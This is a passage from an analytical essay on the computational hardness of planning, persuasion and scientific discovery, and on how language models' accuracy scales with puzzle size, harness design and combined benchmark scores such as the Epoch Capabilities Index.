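The proof uses a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program will never stop, the program stops. Otherwise, it runs forever. An accurate system can't answer "never stops", because the program would then stop. So the program runs forever, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove it. To turn this into a planning problem, Panigrahy and Sharan treat each stage of the program's run as a state, each step as a move and stopping as the goal. No sequence of moves reaches the goal, but the system can't give that answer.

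This isn't much like the planning people do for a living. The people in the proof succeed because they assume the system is accurate, and their own proof fails if it isn't. A system that misses even one problem also doesn't count as human-level under the definition, however many others it solves. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also distinguish their claim from Penrose's much broader one about computers and human mathematicians.

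A version of this result also holds for finite problems, where the task is to decide whether any route connects two points on a map. For any size T, there is a map on which the system must either run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know", even though a proof of fixed length shows that no route exists. Upgrading the system to handle one such map doesn't remove the limit, because there is another such map for the upgraded system.

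### Persuasion as a choice of facts

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) treats persuasion as a choice of which facts to disclose. The model starts with a set of possible situations and the probability that the listener gives to each one. The persuader's claim is true in some of these situations. Each fact on the persuader's list rules out some situations, and the task is to find a selection R such that

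π(claim | R) ≥ p,

where π is the listener's probability for the claim after hearing R, and p is the level of belief that the persuader wants.

Wojtowicz argues that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a message is quick, since the listener only has to cross out the situations that the facts exclude and add up the remaining probabilities. Finding the message can be hard because each new fact may change what the others imply, and 50 facts allow 2^50 selections, or about 10^15. Wojtowicz uses this difference between checking and finding to explain why people accept arguments they didn't come up with, even when all the relevant information is public. It might also explain why litigation and public relations need so much skilled labour.

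The published proof of hardness has a gap. It starts from exact cover, an NP-complete problem in which the solver has to choose sets that together contain every element exactly once. Wojtowicz turns each set into a fact. The chosen facts then prove the claim with certainty if their sets together contain every element and no element is in all of them. But exact cover is stricter, because no two chosen sets may share an element.

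For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the persuasion problem has a solution but the exact cover problem doesn't. The three facts prove the claim because the sets together contain all three numbers and no number is in all of them. There is no exact cover because every pair of sets overlaps and no single set contains all three numbers.

The persuasion problems that Wojtowicz constructs are easy. In each one, the claim is true in exactly one situation, and none of the facts rules that situation out, so disclosing another fact never weakens the case. The persuader can therefore disclose every fact and check whether that is enough to persuade.

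The theorem is still true, though, and can be proved from set cover. Persuasion becomes hard when the same fact both helps and hurts the persuader's case. Suppose a listener has three main doubts, each with weight 3, and one lasting doubt with weight 1 that no fact can remove. The claim is true in three other situations, each with weight 1, so the listener's initial belief in it is 3/13, or 23%. The persuader has three facts. Each removes a different pair of main doubts, but also a different one of the situations where the claim is true.

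| Facts disclosed | Favourable weight left | Weight of doubts left | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Any one | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The same construction works for any number of facts m if each main doubt has weight m. For any k smaller than m, a selection raises belief to at least (m − k)/(m − k + 1) exactly when it removes all the main doubts with at most k facts. Finding such a selection means solving set cover, so persuasion in this model is NP-hard.

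Checking is easy only because the formal model lists every situation with its probability. Thirty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a billion situations, too many for a person to keep track of. The model also assumes that the persuader knows the listener's probabilities exactly, and that the listener takes the facts at face value without asking why the persuader chose these and left out others. Even a perfect check would establish only that the disclosed facts support the claim, which could still be false.

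### Does persuasion need the best message?

The difficulty depends on the belief threshold. In the example, a persuader who needs only 30% belief can pick any fact, while one who needs 50% must pick exactly two. Large problems become hard when the threshold is close to the highest belief any selection of facts can produce. But a campaign that only has to do better than its rival rarely needs to come close to that maximum.

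Finding the most persuasive message is sometimes easy. In Wojtowicz's example, a listener judges an average from a set of measurements. A persuader who wants the average to look high can report the high measurements and leave out the low ones, which takes little more than sorting them. This cherry-picking works because the direction in which each measurement moves the listener doesn't depend on the other measurements.

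Set cover itself has a fast approximate method, which is to keep choosing the fact that removes the most remaining doubts. For 1,000 doubts, this never needs more than about eight times the smallest possible number of facts. A message at that limit would be long and, if facts also have drawbacks, perhaps not very convincing, but the method can also produce shorter ones.

More basically, persuasion may not work by giving people information at all. People also change their minds because a friend asked them to, because they like the speaker, or because they have heard a slogan many times. These methods can work without ruling out any situation the listener thought possible, so Wojtowicz's model doesn't cover them, and its hardness result gives no reason to think they are difficult. Only trials with real listeners can show how much each contributes to persuasion.

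### Discovery as a search for proofs and rules

Of the three, mathematical discovery has the clearest formal version. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. A computer can settle this by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1,000, that means about 2^1000 strings, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the computer finished. Checking one proposed proof takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP, as long as n counts towards the size of the input.

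Gödel argued that if a machine could find proofs of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to it. They would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no reason to think further. The search needs a length limit because Church and Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof at all. Gödel did not expect the machine to take over choosing the axioms. The formal problem also leaves out deciding which statements are worth proving and inventing the definitions that make a proof short enough to find.

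Scientists usually start with data and look for a simple rule behind them. By Valiant's theorem, a short rule that fits enough examples will probably hold for similar cases, but the theorem doesn't give a way to find the rule. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding one can be hard even when the rule is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state as it reads symbols. Suppose a lock with one button is open after one press or three, and shut after none or two. An automaton with two states fits this record, because each press switches between open and shut. With two buttons and ten states there are about 10^23 automata, if those that differ only in how their states are numbered are counted separately. Gold showed that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given record is NP-complete.

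Finding an automaton close to the minimum size is also hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the minimum. A large automaton that stores the whole record is easy to build, but it works like a lookup table, so there is no reason to trust its predictions about new cases.

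Learning an automaton is much easier when the learner can experiment. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can find the smallest automaton in polynomial time if it can test any sequence it likes and receives a counterexample whenever its proposed automaton is wrong. Gold's learner has only the data someone else collected. In the lock example, Angluin's learner could press the buttons itself, but it would still need someone to point out its mistakes.

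### How many experiments a discovery needs

Discovery can also require a minimum number of experiments, which more computing power can't reduce. Suppose that exactly one of a million hypotheses is true and that every experiment has a yes-or-no result. After k experiments there are at most 2^k possible records of results, and the experiments can't distinguish hypotheses that predict the same record. Nineteen experiments allow only 524,288 records, so no method can guarantee finding the true hypothesis with fewer than 20. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't change this, because there are still at most 2^k possible records.

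Finding the true hypothesis among a million in 20 experiments requires each experiment to split the remaining hypotheses roughly in half, and such experiments may not exist. If each experiment can test only one hypothesis, the search may take 999,999 experiments. At one experiment a week, that is about 19,000 years instead of 20 weeks. Skill in designing experiments can therefore greatly reduce the number needed, but not below 20.

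The number of experiments needed depends on how much each one can reveal. An instrument that distinguishes 1,000 values could in principle separate a million hypotheses in two measurements. Errors increase the number. If each yes-or-no result is wrong 10% of the time, it provides at most about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so reliably identifying the right hypothesis takes roughly 38 experiments.

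The limit applies to the number of experiments and doesn't directly determine how long they take. A laboratory that can design all 20 in advance can run them at the same time. The limit also counts only the hypotheses that are still open. If existing data already rule out all but a thousand of the million, ten more experiments are enough, and a better reasoner may be the first to notice that the data do this. But if the true explanation isn't among the million, no number of experiments that only choose among them will find it.

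### Finding, checking and settling for less

If P and NP are different, finding a solution is harder than checking one in much of planning, persuasion and discovery. A reliable check makes it possible to find answers by trial and error. If one attempt in a thousand is right, about 4,600 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, and the check can pick it out. For proofs and short plans in a known world, each attempt takes only computation.

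But checking can take a long time. A plan can be exponentially long, or have to work from a billion starting states. A persuader can check a message against a model of the listener, but has to try it on real people to find out whether the model is right. A scientist may need to run an experiment for each hypothesis. In these cases, 4,600 attempts could mean thousands of conversations or years in a laboratory.

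Problems also differ in how much easier they become when a good answer will do instead of the best one. In Blocksworld, finding a plan at most twice as long as necessary takes linear time, while finding the shortest is NP-hard. Even roughly approximating the smallest automaton is intractable in the worst case. A proof with a false step isn't a proof, although a mathematician can settle for a weaker theorem. Persuasion probably allows the most compromise, since a persuader may need to convince only some listeners.

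## Experiments with puzzles of growing size

Researchers find the size at which a model starts to fail by keeping a puzzle's rules fixed, making the puzzle larger and recording how often the model gets the whole solution right. The Tower of Hanoi suits this design because a program can set up any number of discs and check every move. A model that keeps succeeding far beyond the sizes it could have memorised probably has a general method. When accuracy falls, the model may lack a method or may have made a mistake while carrying out a good one, and sometimes the test is at fault.

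### Long sums and renamed blocks

Nouha Dziri and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They used multiplication and dynamic programming, where a solver builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. One task was to pick the numbers with the largest possible sum from a list, without picking two neighbours. From 4, 5, 4, the best choice is the two fours. The paper suggested that models fail at such tasks because transformers can't compute functions made up of many simple steps. But writing out a chain of thought provably lets transformers compute more functions, as Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, so the explanation doesn't carry over to models that do this.

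PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues also published in 2023, tests whether models can solve planning problems stated in ordinary language. Its puzzles include Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same moves and solutions but different names for the objects and facts (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, so if a model does worse on Mystery Blocksworld, the meanings of the words were helping it on Blocksworld.

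Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured how much ordinary names help a language model in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* by renaming a growing share of the terms in the same Blocksworld problems. The model produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with the ordinary names and 40.0% with every name changed. It never refused to try, but it made more illegal and badly formed moves after the renaming. The number of blocks and the shortest plans stayed the same, so size can't explain the difference.

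PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. They show whether a model depends on familiar words, but they are too small to show how its performance changes as problems grow.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known experiment on puzzle size, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and two less familiar puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

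The researchers tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without this reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and in the main comparisons each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond some size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached this point, although most still had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size as without it.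 They concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

### Which objections hold

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. This is partly right. If each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, 64,000 tokens hold some 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 discs but not for 13, which need 8,191, and any reasoning uses up part of the same budget. But Claude was already failing at eight discs, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens.

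*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer won't fit. This could explain why token counts fall on very large puzzles, but the answer to an eight-disc puzzle does fit.

Another objection in the reply is that some of the puzzles had no solution. This is true of River Crossing with six or more pairs, because a boat for three people can't get that many across under the rules, so failing those puzzles doesn't count against a model. However, three pairs can cross in 11 moves using a boat for two, and Claude made an error at about the fourth move. That puzzle is tiny, with at most 128 arrangements of six people and a boat across two banks. Neither the token limit nor the unsolvable puzzles explain this failure, so it is better evidence of a missing method than anything in the Hanoi results.

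Claude solved five-disc Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues think its training data may have included few River Crossing solutions, whereas Hanoi solutions are common. If they are right, Claude succeeded on the longer puzzle partly because it had been trained on solutions to it.

The critics' proposal to accept other forms of answer, such as a program, is reasonable for Hanoi. A model that writes a correct program for printing the moves has stated a method that works at every size, though it may have copied the program, which is a standard textbook exercise. Writing out a thousand moves one by one tests whether the model can carry out a known method without error. Apple's test with the algorithm supplied supports this reading, because the models still failed when they didn't have to find a method.

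Finally, the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), long plans for a robot carrying balls repeat one simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans require reasoning about goals that interfere with each other. The number of objects is also a poor guide. Debnath and colleagues found that it had an average rank correlation of only 0.66 with the length of the shortest plan, compared with 0.93 for a decades-old estimate calculated as if actions never undo anything.

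### How small errors compound

Even a model with a perfect method will eventually fail if it sometimes slips. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the solution. The chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length that a model completes half the time, set

p^H = 0.5, which gives H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

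| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of solving ten-disc Hanoi (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

To solve ten-disc Hanoi half the time, a model needs a per-move accuracy p of about 0.9993, or one error in roughly 1,500 moves. If the error rate falls to a tenth, the model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps but greatly improves performance on a long task, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

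Compounding can also make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle is 73% with five discs, 53% with six, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. A graph of success against the number of discs would show a steep drop, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same.

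This can't be the whole explanation of Apple's results, though. If a model solves five-disc Hanoi 97% of the time, the formula predicts that it will solve the eight-disc version 78% of the time, but Claude's accuracy there was close to zero. Its errors must have become more frequent as the task went on, or as the puzzle grew.

### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independent steps with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn,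 it would have taken 69 turns for more than half the runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the history was all correct. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones they made. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

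Qwen3 reasoning models didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers then measured how many words a range of models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The biggest models without a chain of thought managed no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add the words in separate groups, so these steps don't all depend on one another as Hanoi moves do.

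Raju and Netrapalli offer another reason why steps don't fail independently. In their account, attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens, and these small disturbances add up over a long text. The model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

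accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Fitting both this formula and the independent one to 97% success with five discs gives very different predictions for larger puzzles:

| Discs | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 78% | 5% |

If noise accumulates, near-perfect results on small problems are very weak evidence of how soon a model will fail on larger ones. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Hanoi, random disc labels ruled out memorised solutions, and the prompt gave a rule for choosing every move. Accuracy still collapsed along the curve the formula predicted. The formula also fitted the results for multiplication and the dynamic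 programming task from *Faith and Fate*.

A good fit doesn't prove the cause, especially as the researchers chose r and q separately for each model and task. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of problem and found a different pattern. Success fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew, much as independent errors would predict.

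Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely in only one case, the addition of long numbers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose and fell erratically with length. When the prompt forced the model to follow one procedure, the results fitted the formula. The researchers suspect that it had been using different procedures for different lengths. If so, a test at one length would measure a procedure that the model might not use at another.

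### A million steps

If errors come from the long text, giving the model a short one should help. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, called a model separately for each move of twenty-disc Hanoi. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and only these carried over to the next prompt.

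Isolated steps failed at about the same rate however many discs there were. But even at 99.9% per step, a model has practically no chance of making 1,048,575 moves in a row without an error. MAKER therefore asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to one alternative and the votes are independent, the chance of accepting the right answer is

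1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little extra computation per step. The actual run used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long reasoning phase, and made no errors.

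Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced repeated errors by discarding badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were often a sign of confusion.

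MAKER shows that a system built from language models can carry out solutions to puzzles larger than those with eight or ten discs, where performance collapsed. It doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy or divided the task into steps, because the researchers supplied both. They also assume that the model is more likely to give the right answer to each step than any particular wrong one. This is easy to check in advance for a Hanoi move. A campaign manager has no such assurance when asking a model what to tell undecided voters, and if the model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers and taking a vote makes that answer more certain to win.

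### Frontier models on large planning problems

Later models do far better at finding plans without such help. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds used in the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt and no tools. The planning programs used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor.

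| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Within about three years, newer results showed that the early PlanBench scores were not a limit on language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost little when the names changed. In four kinds of problem it often recognised the original puzzle from its structure, so training may have helped there. It never recognised the original in the other four kinds, and its totals on those fell by only seven problems out of 141.

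In Blocksworld, Gemini's plans often use the easy method of putting every block on the table first. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so Gemini never had to find the shortest one, which is an NP-hard problem. The models did especially well where the same actions repeat many times. Gemini solved fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in the domain with several planetary rovers (16 of 45 against 31) and in Sokoban (15 against 22), where a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Long plans that repeat a pattern are therefore not good evidence that a model can handle many interacting choices.

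Newer models' performance also falls more slowly as problems grow. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest logic proofs, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on a somewhat lenient measure. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), models were given links between items and had to work out which items were connected. DeepSeek-R1's error rate stayed below 1% with 144 items but was still rising, which suggests that the decline still happens but starts at larger sizes.

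Reasoning and outside checks both change the puzzle size at which models fail. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning and 92 at a low reasoning setting, though the Claude models tested solved no more than six at any setting. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved almost nothing when it had to answer at once, but solved 30% of a small set of puzzles when it could check its work and try again. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used agents that first translated each problem into a formal planning language. With GPT-5.4, the agents solved every problem in three PlanBench categories and over 90% in the fourth, far more than the model alone. The agents made no real difference for Gemini 3 Flash, because the model alone already averaged about 97%.

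### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

The software that passes information between a model and its task, called a harness, can matter as much as the model's reasoning. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. They are closer to open-ended work than Hanoi, where the prompt gives the rules and the goal.

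In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses on the same day, scoring 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

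| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness raised the score more than any change in the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra, with no reasoning effort, scored 34 points higher in the Adapter harness than its best result in the Standard harness. Some early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness, but that gap reflects both a better model and better conditions. OpenAI had reported two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that similar settings tripled its models' scores. With those settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model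 had got past the first.

MAKER improved results by discarding the history of earlier moves, while the Adapter improved them by keeping it, because the tasks differ. In Hanoi, a player needs only the current position and the strategy, so a record of old moves is only a distraction. In ARC-AGI-3, a player learns the rules from earlier turns and may not be able to work them out from the current board. Most open-ended work resembles ARC-AGI-3 in this respect, so a model tested without a good memory may fail at tasks it could do with one.

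ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own software. The higher score matters more for judging whether a capability is out of reach, because anyone deploying a model can choose the harness. Persistence alone doesn't explain that score, since Astra, at the maximum setting in the Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

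### From a collapse to an open-ended task

If a model's accuracy collapses at a certain puzzle size, the model can't reliably finish puzzles of that size with that prompt and harness. To conclude that it lacks a general method, researchers have to rule out slips, lost information and an output limit too short for the answer. For Hanoi, such checks suggest that the failures are mostly due to slips. Claude's failure on the 11-move river crossing is harder to explain by slips, but one model's failure in 2025 doesn't show what later models can do.

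The compounding formula also poorly predicts how long a model could work on an open-ended task, because it assumes a fixed list of steps and no chance to correct mistakes. Sinha and colleagues warn that in realistic tasks, the number of actions and the difficulty of each depend on the plan chosen. This is one reason evaluators of long tasks usually measure length in human working time instead of steps.

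Correcting errors can let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps. If it repairs none of them, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. But a model can repair only the errors it notices, and mistakes in a campaign often produce no evidence that they were made.

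## Test scores compared with results in real work

A puzzle tests a model on one kind of task, but companies and governments usually judge a model by its scores on many tests. If those scores rise and fall together, they may all reflect one general ability, which the model could also use in work that nobody has tested. That would help to show that models use the same skill in bounded and open-ended tasks. Evidence could come from the scores themselves and from what happens when people use high-scoring models in their work.

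### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the best-known combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most models have been tested on only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

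The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

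The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on test X, and model B scores 50% on test Y. A third model took both tests and scored 80% on X and 20% on Y. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is about 14 points above the difficulty of X and 14 points below that of Y. Test Y is therefore about 28 points harder than X, and B is about 28 points more capable than A.

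Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and every other model placed relative to these two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that arbitrary units make the index harder to interpret than METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, but let it combine many more benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully captures what a model can do, but theirs predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounts for 71% of the variation on average. It did less well on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in existing software, overestimating the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimating that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

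The index also doesn't measure abilities that its benchmarks don't test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Persuasion isn't a category, so a high score is evidence of persuasive ability only if that ability rises with the tested ones.

### Is there one general factor?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category.

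Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, and many explain this with a general factor of intelligence. Their method, factor analysis, looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied it to 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor, which correlated at about 0.6 with the models' number of parameters.

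Other studies found more factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight across 60. Zhu (2026) explains in *One Capability or Many?* that the number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the differences to changes in the models studied and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few abilities.

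A strong general factor doesn't guarantee that every pair of tests is related. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Yet scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test that wasn't one of the five. That figure may come from very few models, since the study accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

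A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or the computing power used to train it. Researchers usually derive one by training a series of models, but Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) derived theirs from existing models, an approach known as observational scaling laws. They used the overlap between tests to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few combined measures, and found that these predicted performance on other tasks, including some in which the model acts as an agent. This is evidence that ordinary test scores help predict performance on agentic tasks, at least for the models of that time. But the agentic tasks were themselves benchmarks rather than real work, and the predictions assume that later models will improve in a similar pattern.

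### Why scores can rise together without a shared skill

A high correlation may show only that newer models are better at everything. Take six invented models from three generations, each with a score in programming and one in negotiation:

| Generation | Model | Programming | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
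| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between programming and negotiation scores is 0.92. But within each generation, the model with the higher programming score has the lower negotiation score. Someone choosing between E and F for a negotiation would therefore be wrong to pick the one with the higher programming score. The high correlation comes entirely from differences between generations, which could arise because the developers worked on the two skills separately.

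Training aimed at one test can break the pattern. Suppose a company trains model D further on many programming problems, producing a new model that scores 95 on programming but still scores 50 on negotiation. A straight line fitted to the original six models predicts a negotiation score of 92 for the new model, 42 points too high. The correlation is still 0.75 after adding the new model to the data, so a researcher who looked only at that figure might not notice that the prediction had failed.

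Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the general factor in real scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one they would be little help in predicting an ability that nobody had trained or tested.

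Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. A general component captured about half the variation in scores, and the next largest component separated models that are good at agentic tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding. But this second component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, though outsiders can't easily tell what a model was trained on.

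Zhu's August 2026 study is the newest attempt to measure how much of the general factor reflects release dates. It uses a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. The main analysis covers 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half the variation in that factor.

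When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so its size is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training. The remaining part of the scores can help someone choose between models released at about the same time.

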